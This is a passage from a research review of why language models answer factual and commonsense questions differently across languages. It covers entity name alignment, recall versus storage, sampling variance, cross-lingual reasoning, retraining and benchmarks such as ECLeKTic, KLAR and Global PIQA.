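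The disagreement therefore affects the claim that models "think in English" more than the claim that languages share a representation, which Fierro and colleagues' patching supports without using the logit lens. Lu and colleagues' error counts do depend on the logit lens. If an answer is present in a form that the lens can't read, their count of errors that start early is too high.

### Does the model recognize the name?

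Most of this work examines the last token, where the answer forms. An error could also start at the subject's name. If the model doesn't connect フランス with France, it can't use what it learned in English about France's capital to answer a question in Japanese.

*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares consistency with entity alignment, the ability to match an entity's names across languages. Several of the researchers also worked on KLAR and the OLMo-7B frequency study. To measure alignment, the team had 12 models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters translate the subjects and answers of all the KLAR facts, in both directions, for all 136 pairs of the 17 languages. They then compared the results with the overlap in correct answers between languages.

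Language pairs with better alignment also had more overlap, with a correlation above 0.7 for subjects and above 0.5 for answers in every model. This doesn't show that name recognition is the cause, because a model that is good at two languages will both translate names and answer questions well in them.

Liu and colleagues tested individual facts, and called a fact aligned if the model translated its subject or answer correctly in at least one direction. Models answered fewer than 10% of unaligned facts correctly in both languages. But alignment did not guarantee correct answers. Nearly all the facts were aligned for Gemma 12B, yet it answered only 64% correctly in both languages. For OLMo 1B, 59% were aligned, and it could have answered at most 20% of those correctly in both. A model can translate a name on request and still fail to use it when answering a question. Lu and colleagues found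 that Llama-3.2-3B's late layers behaved only partly the same way when the model translated a word as when it recalled a fact.

### Putting the English name into the question

Liu and colleagues next changed the questions themselves. The Japanese question about the capital of France has three versions:

| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Original | フランスの首都はどこにありますか?答えは: |
| English name instead of the Japanese one | Franceの首都はどこにありますか?答えは: |
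| English name beside the Japanese one | フランス (France) の首都はどこにありますか?答えは: |

All three prompts mean "Where is France's capital located? The answer is:", and the expected answer is パリ, the Japanese for Paris. In the original, the model has to recognize フランス, find the capital and write it in Japanese. Replacing フランス with the English name means the model no longer has to recognize the Japanese name, but it still has to find the capital and write it in Japanese, because "Paris" in Latin letters would count as wrong. Adding the English name leaves the Japanese one in place, so the model can use either.

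| Model | Accuracy: original | Replaced | Added | Overlap: original | Replaced | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 51% | 56% | 58% | 51% | 56% | 60% |
| Gemma 12B | 73% | 75% | 76% | 78% | 81% | 83% |
| LLaMA 8B | 71% | 75% | 76% | 74% | 80% | 82% |
| OLMo 1B | 27% | 28% | 31% | 27% | 24% | 28% |
| OLMo 13B | 43% | 54% | 56% | 39% | 52% | 55% |

Adding the English name alongside the native one worked better than replacing the native one in all 12 models. OLMo 13B gained the most. It was trained mainly on English text, so it probably stores many facts whose subjects it fails to identify in other languages. OLMo 1B may store too few facts for the English name to help much; replacing the native name even lowered its overlap. Gains were larger in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports a related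 effect on ECLeKTic, where using names from the source language closed 60–70% of the gap.

Failure to recognize names thus explains some of the errors, but Gemma 12B still got a quarter of the questions wrong when they included the English name. Some of the gains may also come from having any English word in the question, which could help the model use its English knowledge even if it had recognized the Japanese name. Adding an unrelated English word would test this.

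In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested recognition more directly by asking models whether two names, such as a stage name and a birth name, belonged to the same person. For Marathi questions about 601 matching pairs, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered "yes" 35.1% of the time when the names were in Latin letters and 8.5% when they were in Devanagari, the usual script for Marathi. When the names belonged to different people, it almost always answered "no".

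Much of this failure came from a bias towards answering "no". On a held-out set of Devanagari pairs, adding one constant to every "yes" score raised accuracy, averaged over matching and non-matching pairs, from 52.5% to 87.9%. The model could usually tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, though slightly less well than in Latin letters. In patching tests, the second name mattered most in the middle layers, well before the final switch of language, but only 12 to 24 pairs per language were suitable.

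### Where frequency could come in

A model may connect a rare name poorly to its entity even if it knows the entity well in English. For example, the Chinese name of a minor Canadian town rarely appears in the training data, so the model may not link it to the English articles about the town. The different scripts make this harder because the two names share no tokens. In an experiment by Gaber and colleagues, separate tokens alone were enough to block transfer between two copies of English.

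No study here directly tests whether names that are rare in the question's language cause more failures at recognition. Such a test would require counting each name in the training text of that language and choosing facts the model knows in English. Liu and colleagues measured recognition but didn't count names. Gopal and colleagues found that automatic spelling in Latin letters brought no reliable improvement, although it cut the number of tokens by a third to a half. It reproduced the usual Latin spelling for fewer than 5% of the names. This suggests that the model needs a familiar spelling and not just a familiar alphabet, but Gopal and colleagues didn't measure how often the model had seen each spelling.

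Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026) come closer to measuring the effect of rarity in *Think Before You Link*. The task is to match a name in a Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil or Vietnamese text with an accompanying picture to the title of an English Wikipedia article. The best earlier model was right 81% of the time overall, but only about 43% for the 5% of entities with the fewest page views. But page views are only a rough guide to frequency, and the model may also know little about these entities in English, in which case the foreign name isn't the problem.

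In the Persian experiment, restoring the names through neutral sentences didn't improve accuracy on statements, which counts against a simple version of the idea. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* suggests that such sentences may teach the model a shallow, Persian-only representation of the entity. If so, more mentions of a name wouldn't by themselves connect it with what the model knows in English.

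Errors that arise in the last layers suggest that the frequency of the answer's name is the cause, rather than the frequency of the subject's name. If 多伦多 (Toronto) is much more common in Chinese text than 渥太华 (Ottawa), the model could output 多伦多 even though its earlier layers had already identified Ottawa as the answer.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation for late errors, though. Lu and colleagues corrected many of them by adding a vector at layer 21 that contained nothing about individual names, so the model had seen those names often enough to write them. Rarity may still have made the names easier to lose. Comparing the frequency of the right and wrong names in each late error would help show whether it did. If the wrong name is usually more common, frequency probably contributes at this stage. If common and rare answers are lost equally often, the fault is more likely in how the model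 switches languages.

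## Is the fact missing or hard to retrieve?

A wrong answer can mean that the model never learned the fact or that it failed to retrieve it. The model had already stored the fact if it answers correctly when asked again, given a different prompt or lightly retrained on other facts, as long as none of these steps supplied the answer.

Recovering the answer suggests that the model stores the fact, but failing to recover it doesn't show that the fact is missing, because nobody may have found the right prompt. The best evidence that a fact is missing is failure across models and languages. For example, *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) calls a question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models together do no better than chance on it in both English and the local language. A recovered answer can also mislead, because a helpful prompt may contain a clue and repeated attempts allow more lucky guesses.

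### Facts that models store but don't recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They couldn't look inside models such as GPT-5, so they defined storage by behaviour. Two tasks tested storage. In one, the model saw the article's text up to the answer, typically about 100 words, and had to complete the sentence. In the other, it saw the same text with a question in place of the last sentence. To test recall, the researchers asked four questions without the article, two of them in reverse. For the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question asks for the club and a reverse question asks for the band.

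Each model answered every question eight times and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. A fact counted as stored if the model passed at least one of the two storage tasks, and as recalled if it passed all four questions.

By these rules, the strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34%. They still failed on 11–12% when they could reason in writing before answering. Smaller models more often lacked the fact altogether. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 lacked 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

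Rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Without written reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least viewed. Calderon and colleagues conclude that large models have learned most rare facts but have trouble recalling them. If so, rarity still causes errors, but mainly by making stored facts harder to recall.

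The definitions exaggerate this contrast, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it passes all four. If a model independently passed each task, of either kind, 95% of the time for popular facts and 85% of the time for rare ones, the stored share would fall only from 99.8% to 97.8%, but the recalled share would fall from 81% to 52%. Rarity would seem to harm recall in particular, even though it affected all the tasks equally. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the distortion is probably smaller.

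Under a less demanding rule that counts only the direct questions, GPT-5 still failed to recall about 17% of the facts it had stored. Written reasoning helped reasoning models recover 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall, but only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. Easier facts might pass both tests more often, but the size of the difference suggests that the storage tasks do detect stored knowledge. Models may not make full use of reasoning to recall facts by default. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning can teach them to reason in ways that improve recall.

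Calderon and colleagues varied the wording and direction of the questions but not the language, so it would take a separate test to find out whether the same explanation holds across languages.

### Consistently wrong or just less certain?

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) study how a model's answers vary when it receives the same question several times (*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, the revised version of "Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint"). One of their questions is when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was established. The answer, 1992, comes from an article that exists only in the Hindi Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Flash answers correctly in Hindi but often wrongly in Hebrew.

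If the model doesn't recognize the name in Hebrew, its guesses could fall anywhere in history. If it is merely less certain, they should scatter around 1992. Piratla and colleagues call the first kind of error biased and the second unbiased. They assume that a model gives each possible answer k a score z_k and then draws an answer at random with probability

p(k) = e^(α·z_k) / (e^(α·z₁) + … + e^(α·z_m))

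Here m is the number of possible answers and α determines how strongly the model favours the highest-scoring ones. With probability π, a question has the same scores in the target language as in the source language, but a different, usually smaller, α. Otherwise, it has different scores and a different highest-scoring answer.

Suppose three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The model gives the first answer 87% of the time with α = 2 in the source language, but only 51% of the time with α = 0.5 in the target language. A single attempt in the target language often fails, but a majority vote over many attempts would usually succeed because the first answer is still the most common.

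Here, an answer is "biased" if it differs from the answer in the source language, whether or not the source-language answer is true. A model that usually answers 1990 in both Hindi and Hebrew therefore makes no biased error.

The account makes three predictions:

- If errors are unbiased, reducing the random variation should make answers in the two languages agree more often.
- If errors are biased, reducing it far enough should make agreement disappear, because each language settles on its own favourite.
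- If errors are unbiased, greater confidence in the source language should bring greater confidence in the target language.

The third prediction comes with a formula. If s is the probability of the favourite answer in the source language, t is its probability in the target language, and γ is the target α divided by the source α (at most 1), then

t ≥ 1 / (1 + (m − 1)^(1−γ) · ((1 − s)/s)^γ)

With ten possible answers and γ = 0.5, a source confidence of 90% guarantees a target confidence of at least 50%, and 99% guarantees at least 77%.

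### Asking ten times

The simplest way to reduce variation is to set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most probable token at every step. For Kreeda Bharti, this made Gemini answer 1986 every time, while its answers at the normal temperature averaged 1991.7, with a spread of 8.4 years. Piratla and colleagues conclude that changing the temperature introduces its own bias, so they combine ten answers sampled at the normal temperature instead. Their example also shows a weakness of averages, since a mean close to 1992 doesn't imply that 1992 was the most common answer.

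The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on ECLeKTic, whose facts come from articles that exist in only one of 12 Wikipedias. They converted the answers into vectors that represent meaning, then measured the distance between the average answer in the article's language and the average answer in the other languages. The distance shrank as they combined more answers. For about 90% of the questions, it ended up within the range they would expect between correct answers that are worded differently. On a multiple-choice test that mixes languages within a question, the estimate was 95%.

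These figures cover all questions, including those that a model answers equally well in every language, so they don't mean that 90–95% of language-dependent errors are due to chance variation. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 59.9% of the time in the source language and 49.0% in the others. If 10% of the questions were biased, they could in principle account for nearly all the 11-point gap. The distance measure also pools eleven target languages, so errors in different directions can partly cancel out.

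Questions that ask for a year are a clearer test, because a program can check the answers exactly. When ten answers were combined, the accuracy gap between source and target languages was no longer statistically significant for three of the four models shown. This supports the variance account, but such questions make up only 18% of ECLeKTic, or about 70 of its 384 originals, so the test could miss a moderate gap. Agreement between languages also rose with confidence in the source language, which matches the third prediction. This is weaker support, because facts a model has learned well might transfer better for other reasons.

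Piratla and colleagues next put five translations of each question into the prompt beside the original. They left out translations in the source language's script, so that the model couldn't simply read the original name. Accuracy rose mainly in the target languages:

| Model | Source language | Other languages | Source, with translations | Others, with translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9% | 49.0% | 57.6% | 54.5% |
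| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.9% | 66.9% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 36.3% | 39.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 58.6% | 65.9% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3% | 30.9% | 51.4% | 42.9% |

The average gap fell from 8.6 to 3.3 points. The translations don't contain the answers, so the models must have stored or guessed those they recovered. But a translation can make an unfamiliar name recognizable or correct a misleading word, so the gain isn't necessarily due to lower variance.

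Translations didn't help everywhere. For questions that came from Hebrew or Indonesian articles and were asked in those two languages, translations lowered the share that four of six models answered correctly in both the source and target languages. GPT-5's share fell from 46.6% to 31.0%. This subset is small, but the result doesn't fit the claim that the findings hold for every combination of languages.

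When Piratla and colleagues inspected some of the questions that still looked biased after ten attempts, they found translation errors. In one question, the Chinese translation had changed the festival name "Rock Basement" to something closer to "Rock Cellar". The model answered correctly once they restored the original name.

### Borrowed names and the hill of Pavagadh

Names seem to cause much of the accuracy gap on other questions too. When Piratla and colleagues wrote the entities in an ECLeKTic question as in the source language and kept the rest in the target language, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60–70% of the accuracy lost between source and target. The remaining gap was not statistically significant. The source-language name doesn't contain the answer, so the models had probably stored many of these facts but failed to connect them with the translated name. However, the name also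 shows which language the subject comes from, which can help the models guess.

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, found a much smaller effect in models that reason before answering. They started the model's reasoning with a sentence that gave the entity's name in the source language. As a control, they used the same opening without the name. Averaged over three models, the name raised ECLeKTic accuracy by 2.1 points when the question and source had different scripts, and by 0.5 points when they shared one. By their figures, this narrowed the accuracy gap between the two groups of questions by about a quarter, from 6.5 to 5.0 points.

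The two percentages aren't directly comparable because they measure different gaps and come from different models. The models in the later study nearly always reason in English, so they may already have worked out some of the original names. The control also matters because the opening sentence alone helped one model slightly.

A regression by Bandarkar and colleagues also suggests that script matters. After controlling for the model, the source language and reading ability in the question's language, they found that a shared script raised the chance of a correct answer on ECLeKTic by 12 percentage points. Neither a shared language family nor asking in the source language itself had a detectable further effect. Hard-to-translate names could explain part of this, since names are easier to get wrong when the script changes.

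Piratla and colleagues give an example of models answering correctly in languages where a name never appears, which would be unexpected if models depended on names they have seen. One question, from a Hindi article, is which body part of the Goddess fell at the hill of Pavagadh. Models answer correctly in almost every language, although the web mentions Pavagadh only in Hindi, English and Korean. Across six languages with different scripts, the number of languages in which an entity appears on the web had little relation to the number in which the model answered correctly.

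This rules out the simplest version of the frequency explanation, that a model must have seen the name in the language of the question. Weaker versions are still possible. English text about Pavagadh may supply the fact, and a model can often work out a transliterated name from its sound. The comparison also counts languages rather than mentions, so an entity mentioned once in Korean counts the same as one mentioned thousands of times. ECLeKTic's entities are nearly all obscure outside their own language, and this narrow range of frequencies makes any correlation hard to see. In the Persian experiment, by contrast, removing the subjects' names from the training text lowered accuracy sharply, although the model still answered some questions correctly.

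### Reasoning through another language

If a fact is easier to retrieve in one language than in another, a model might recover it by switching languages before it answers. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) asked models to do this without giving them new information about the subject. In the most successful single-attempt version, the model first considers where the fact comes from, then chooses a language, answers in it and translates the answer back.

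| How the model answers | Accuracy on ECLeKTic |
|---|---|
| Directly | 38.4% |
| After reasoning in the question's language | 44.6% |
| After reasoning in English | 47.6% |
| 13 attempts in the question's language, then a choice among them | 50.6% |
| After reasoning in the source language, named by the researchers | 51.0% |
| After considering the fact's origin and choosing a language | 53.1% |
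| 13 attempts of the previous kind, then a choice among them | 59.3% |

Extra reasoning alone doesn't explain the improvement. Reasoning in the question's language added 6 points, while choosing another language added 15 with about the same compute. One attempt in a well-chosen language did slightly better than thirteen in the question's language. Repeated attempts in the question's language still added 12 points, as the variance account would predict.

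The method also helped with facts that have Wikipedia coverage in every language tested. On a sample of such facts from CLIKE, a set of simple fill-in questions in 13 languages, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 70.4%. Evidently, a model can fail to recall a fact in the question's language even when some text in that language covers it.

Three of the published examples show that some recovered answers were not stored facts. In one, a Japanese question asks which company built the Preconsa district. When the model reasoned in English, it turned the name into "Prikon" and found nothing. When it reasoned in Spanish, it recognized "Preconsa" and answered with the company PRECONSA, which the correct spelling had practically given away.

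An Italian question about where the lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz studied is better evidence. In English, the model answered the University of Buenos Aires, an obvious guess for an Argentine. In Spanish, it correctly answered the National University of La Plata, a name that does not appear in the question. A third question asks for an ingredient of the drink Gloriao. In English, the model answered lemon zest. In Portuguese, it considered coffee and lemon peel before correctly choosing coffee. It may have been uncertain in both languages. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* notes evidence that recall, shortcuts and guesswork activate different mechanisms in a model, so internal measurements might help distinguish such cases.

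Diskind and colleagues also report that, with the best method, at least one of the thirteen attempts was right 81.7% of the time. They warn that luck can inflate this figure. A model with a 10% chance of guessing an answer would produce it at least once in thirteen attempts 75% of the time. The 59.3% figure is safer because it also requires the model to pick the right answer from its attempts.

### Retraining on other facts

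Light retraining can test for stored knowledge if the training examples don't contain the tested facts. In *PolyFact*, von Rad and colleagues built 58,807 multiple-choice questions in 12 languages and used most of them to retrain two models. OLMo 2 7B was originally trained mainly on English, and Qwen 2.5 7B on a more multilingual mix. They tested both models on open questions from KLAR, after removing those that overlapped with the retraining set, so any gains can't come from learning the tested facts during retraining.

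The team compared four kinds of retraining:

- Supervised fine-tuning shows the model the right answer in each language separately.
- DCO brings the model's answer probabilities for the same question in different languages closer together.
- CM-Align uses the model's behaviour in English as a guide for the other languages.
- Reinforcement learning lets the model answer in all 12 languages. It gains a point for each correct answer, loses half a point for any answer that isn't among the options, and gains an extra point if all 12 are correct.

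They also tried continued training on ordinary translated text, mostly from TED talks. KLAR includes seven of the training languages and ten others:

| Training | OLMo, 7 trained languages | OLMo, 10 others | Qwen, 7 trained languages | Qwen, 10 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 24.6% | 13.3% | 47.7% | 35.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +1.3 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| DCO | +6.3 | +4.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
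| CM-Align | +11.8 | +8.9 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | +8.4 | +5.9 | +9.4 | +8.2 |
| Translated text | −7.5 | −5.0 | −8.8 | −12.0 |

The gains in the ten other languages are the strongest evidence that Qwen already stored the facts. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy in these languages by 8.2 points, although the retraining data included no text in them and none of the tested facts.

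The recovered facts may not have been hard to retrieve. Before retraining, the most common failure was an incoherent answer, such as a random number or the word "what". Fixing these answers produced most of the gain from reinforcement learning. Much of the retraining therefore taught the models to give a proper answer, so the problem it fixed was closer to a language effect than to a failure to find the fact.

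Training on translated text had the opposite effect. OLMo's accuracy on open questions fell by almost a third in the trained languages, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed, so it could still recognize about as many right answers as before. Someone who looked only at the open questions might wrongly conclude that the model had forgotten the facts.

Bandarkar and colleagues tried a narrower kind of retraining, using a few hundred examples of a model reasoning about what a transliterated name might originally have been. This raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy on ECLeKTic from 18.1% to 18.9%. The gain is too small for us to infer much about how many facts the model had stored.

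### More agreement, right or wrong

Several of these methods make answers more consistent between languages, but this indicates better retrieval only if the answers are also right. Before retraining, OLMo answered 1.7% of the PolyFact questions correctly in all 12 languages and gave the same wrong answer in all 12 to another 1.5%. DCO raised the share of consistently correct answers by 4.7 points and the share of consistently wrong ones by 2.6, so more than a third of the added agreement was on wrong answers.

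The test can also create false agreement between languages. In an early version of PolyFact, a rule that ignored the question and chose the option that was most often the right answer to other questions scored 70%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The rule worked because the right answers were more common entities than the wrong ones. A model that learned this shortcut could use it in every language and appear both knowledgeable and consistent. A revised version replaced the wrong options with entities that were right answers to other questions about as often as the correct option, and the rule's score fell to 29%.

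Diskind and colleagues tried to separate agreement from accuracy. They sorted pairs of answers on CLIKE into those where both were right, one was right or neither was. They then calculated how much agreement they would expect if a method changed only the sizes of these three groups:

expected agreement = sum over the groups of (old agreement rate in the group × new share of pairs in the group)

Reasoning through a fixed set of languages and combining the results raised agreement from 49.8% to 74.1%, while the formula predicted 68.1%. The paper describes the extra 6 points as a gain in consistency beyond accuracy. But two right answers nearly always agree, and a right answer seldom agrees with a wrong one, so most of the extra agreement must come from pairs in which both answers were wrong. Predictable behaviour may be useful in itself, but this part of the gain doesn't show that the model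 recovered any facts.

### Making English answers resemble Bulgarian ones

Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, tried to change which answers a model prefers. Many of the questions have several defensible answers. For example, Boris Spassky was a Soviet chess champion who later became a French citizen, so a question about his citizenship could be answered with either the Soviet Union or France.

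Manev first measured how much four models' answers differed between English, German, Spanish, Swedish, Bulgarian and Korean. Each model answered every question ten times at each of two temperatures, with varied wording. A program translated the answers into standard English forms, and the frequency of each answer served as an estimate of its probability. Manev compared these frequencies using the Jensen–Shannon distance. For two sets of answer frequencies P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

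distance = √( ½ · Σ P·log₂(P/M) + ½ · Σ Q·log₂(Q/M) )

The sums run over all the answers. The distance is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two sets have no answer in common. If a model answered "Russia" eight times and "France" twice in English, but gave each answer five times in Spanish, the distance would be 0.27.

The average distance between answers in two languages ranged from 0.13 (Spanish and Swedish) to 0.28 (Bulgarian and Korean). By subject, it was 0.41 for occupations, which people can describe in many ways, and 0.13 for capitals. Some of this distance is sampling noise, since two sets of ten answers in the same language would differ by about 0.15 on average if a model were evenly split between two answers. Manev found similar patterns at both temperatures and concluded that the differences are systematic. Repeating the comparison within one language would show how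 large the differences are without the noise.

Manev then tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. One method was a persona prompt, which told the model to answer like a typical person born, raised and living in the relevant country. Another, activation steering, added a fixed vector inside the model, much as Lu and colleagues did. A third retrained a small add-on to the model to prefer the answers it gave in the other language. On held-out questions where the preferred answers differed, all three reduced the distance:

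| Target language | No change | Persona prompt | Steering | Retrained add-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.490 | 0.504 | 0.501 |
| German | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.436 | 0.458 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 | 0.462 |

The improvements for Spanish were not statistically significant. For Bulgarian and German, the persona prompt did best without any change to the model. Manev concludes that the inconsistency is at least partly a selection problem, in which the model has several answers available and the prompt's language affects which one it gives.

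The persona prompt contains no answers, but it names a country, which is a strong hint for four of the seven kinds of question (citizenship, country of origin, city of origin and language). A model told to think like a Bulgarian may answer "Bulgaria" more often without recalling anything about the person in the question. Comparing these four kinds of question with those about occupations would show how much the hint contributes.

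Steering also affected questions that needed no correction. In one Bulgarian setting, it moved the model's answers further from the target on 182 ordinary subjects and closer on only 36. Even the successful changes may not have made the answers more accurate, because the distance falls whenever English answers move towards Bulgarian ones, whether or not the Bulgarian answers are right. Applying Manev's method for grading correctness to the answers before and after each intervention would show how many changes were improvements.

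## Do commonsense errors follow the same pattern?

Language-dependent errors also occur with ordinary kinds of things, such as animals, foods and tools, and not only with the named people, places and works that most of the questions so far have been about. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SCoRE*, describe a model's answers about the mandarin fish, a river fish that people in China commonly eat. The model treated it as a freshwater fish in Chinese, which is correct, but as a saltwater fish in English. The researchers speculate, without a count, that the difference comes from how often the fish appears in each language's training text.

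The error could also come from an ambiguity in the English name. "Mandarin fish" can also mean a small, brightly coloured reef fish kept in saltwater aquariums, but the usual Chinese name for the river fish, 鳜鱼, doesn't have this second meaning. The model may have learned enough about both fish but answered about the wrong one. Repeating the English question with "Chinese perch", another name for the river fish, would help test this, though "perch" itself hints at fresh water.

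Zhan and colleagues used a program to generate puzzles from a hand-built collection of 707 entities. A typical puzzle places four animals in zoo enclosures and gives clues about which can swim or how many legs they have. Misjudging one property can make the whole solution wrong. On questions about nature, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 89.8% in Chinese and 84.3% in English, and GPT-4o scored 68.2% and 65.7%. On questions about family and other social ties, o1-preview did much better in English, scoring 71.7% against 49.7% in Chinese. A general weakness in one language wouldn't produce this reversal. Chinese has separate words for older and younger siblings and for relatives on each side of the family, so the social puzzles may themselves be harder in Chinese.

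### Rare words and unwritten properties

A model may misjudge a property of something because it has rarely seen the word for it. To take an invented example, Icelandic text may mention tapirs so rarely that a model learns from it only that a tapir is an animal. If asked in Icelandic whether a tapir is bigger than a badger, the model has to guess, unless it connects the Icelandic word with what it learned in English. It could also mistake the word for another, as Llama-3-70B did with the Hindi name for Dijon in the tests by Aggarwal and colleagues.

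Models can also make errors about common things, because people seldom write down what everyone knows. A writer who mentions a spoon and a bathtub has no reason to add that the bathtub is larger. Because of this tendency, called reporting bias, a thing can have a high entity frequency while text almost never states its most obvious properties. A model then has to infer them from indirect evidence, such as mentions of people sitting in bathtubs.

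*oLMpics* (2019) tested such inferences in English with sentences like "The size of a camel is usually much ___ than the size of a …", where the model chose between "larger" and "smaller". RoBERTa-large, an English model, showed some ability to compare sizes, while the other models started at chance. Most of RoBERTa-large's errors were between things of similar size, but it also failed on comparisons with the sun, even though "sun" is a common word. In those comparisons, it mostly answered "larger" whatever the rest of the sentence contained.

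### When the right answer depends on the place

The bride usually wears white at an American wedding and red at a traditional Chinese or Indian one. A model that answers "white" in English and "red" in Chinese may therefore be right both times, and a test that accepts only one colour would wrongly count one of those answers as an error. *GEOMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by naming the country in every question, so that the answer for traditional Chinese weddings is "red" in any language.

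Their questions cover 16 topics in five countries, and each question exists in English, Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili. The model chooses from a list of candidates, and the score corrects for its general preference for certain words:

score = log-probability with the country named − log-probability without it

Without this correction, a model might choose "knives" over "chopsticks" for China merely because "knives" is more common in its training text.

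The 11 models, all from 2022 or earlier, mostly scored between 30% and 40%, which was 2 to 15 points above chance. Yin and colleagues also recorded which language gave each model its best score for each country. Iran was the only country for which the local language came out on top:

| Country | Language that was best for the most models |
|---|---|
| United States | Persian |
| China | English |
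| India | English |
| Iran | Persian |
| Kenya | Chinese and Persian (tied) |

Yin and colleagues suggest that reporting bias is the reason. People in India have little cause to write about which side of the car the driver sits on, but a foreign visitor might mention it. As evidence, the researchers counted how often related words appear together in Wikipedia. "China", "rice" and "staple food" appear together 25 times in English, and their Chinese equivalents 3 times. But the English Wikipedia has 7.6 times as many sentences, so the rates are nearly equal, at 0.34 and 0.32 per million sentences. The American example fits this explanation better. "Bread" as a staple food of the United States appears 0.10 times per million sentences in English and 0.32 in Chinese, though the Chinese figure again comes from only three mentions.

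The ranking of languages is also less reliable than it looks. All 11 models answered questions about the United States best in Persian, even though they did poorly in Persian overall. They are unlikely to have all learned American customs from Persian text. Each country has only 25 different questions per language, each worded in five ways, so a few Persian sentences that happen to favour the American answers could have produced the result. The newer models that Aggarwal and colleagues tested on named entities did best in a country's own language, though a bias toward naming that country may have helped them.

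### Words that cover different things

Two languages may also categorize things differently. Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022) point out in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* that the Danish word *kop* can mean either "cup" or "mug". They also cite a collection of concepts from several non-Western cultures in which about a quarter of the concepts had no match in a large English dictionary database. The best answer to a Danish question about whether a *kop* has a handle may therefore differ from the best answer for an English "cup", even if the model understands both questions correctly.

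The same can happen with abstract words. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) examined what models count as "knowing how" to do something. One model, Copilot, gave different judgements in different languages, in line with those of human speakers. The paper argues that such answers can contradict each other and both be correct.

Translation can even remove the distinction a question is about. *mCSQA* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2024) gives the example of a question about how to make a cake, with the options "roast", "broil", "grill", "toast" and "bake". In Japanese, all five become 焼く, so no option is better than the others. Similarly, a Japanese question about how elderly people refer to themselves offers five words for "I", all of which become "me" in English.

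Sakai and colleagues conclude that translated tests can't measure this kind of common sense, so they built separate questions in each of eight languages. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions from ConceptNet, a multilingual database of everyday concepts, and then tried to answer them. The questions it got right became the easy set, and those it got wrong became the hard set if two human reviewers agreed on the answer.

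Sakai and colleagues then trained an older model, XLM-RoBERTa-large, on the questions in one language and tested it in the others. For most language pairs, it lost less than 10% of its accuracy on the easy questions but more than 20% on the hard ones, compared with a model trained and tested in the same language. They take this as a sign that hard questions need knowledge specific to a language.

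The hard set may also contain more faulty questions, since people did worse on it too. Much of the necessary knowledge evidently isn't specific to one language. The model scored 80.0% in English after training on the seven other languages, and 77.5% after training on English alone. Having about seven times as many training questions probably helped, but those questions couldn't have taught the model anything that only English speakers know.

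### Neutral questions and local ones

*Global PIQA* (2025), built by more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries, is the largest collection of such questions. Its native items cover 136 language varieties, with 100 questions in each and two possible answers per question. Speakers of each language wrote them, and about 60% involve local foods, customs or other things particular to the culture. The parallel items are the same 103 questions in 131 varieties, with four possible answers each. Two English speakers wrote these about the properties and uses of ordinary objects and avoided anything local. Native speakers then corrected machine translations of the questions.

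Differences in vocabulary affected even the neutral questions. The team had to drop a question about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both. Urhobo, a Nigerian language, has its own color words only for red, white and black, so the translator borrowed words for blue and yellow. Ekpeye, also from Nigeria, has no words for north, south, east or west, and the team removed two questions from the Ekpeye version.

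The strongest commercial models, including some from 2026, average over 90% on both parts. The best open model in the comparison, Google's Gemma 4 31B, averages 88.1% on the parallel items in European languages but only 60.5% in languages of sub-Saharan Africa. In a few languages, even the best model of all does badly. The two parts have different numbers of options, so the table also gives each score after a correction for guessing:

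corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Language | Parallel items | Corrected | Native items | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33% | 11% | 65% | 30% |
| Idoma | 37% | 16% | 75% | 50% |
| Isoko | 60% | 47% | 96% | 92% |
| Urhobo | 66% | 55% | 89% | 78% |
| Lingala | 92% | 89% | 72% | 44% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 93% | 76% | 52% |

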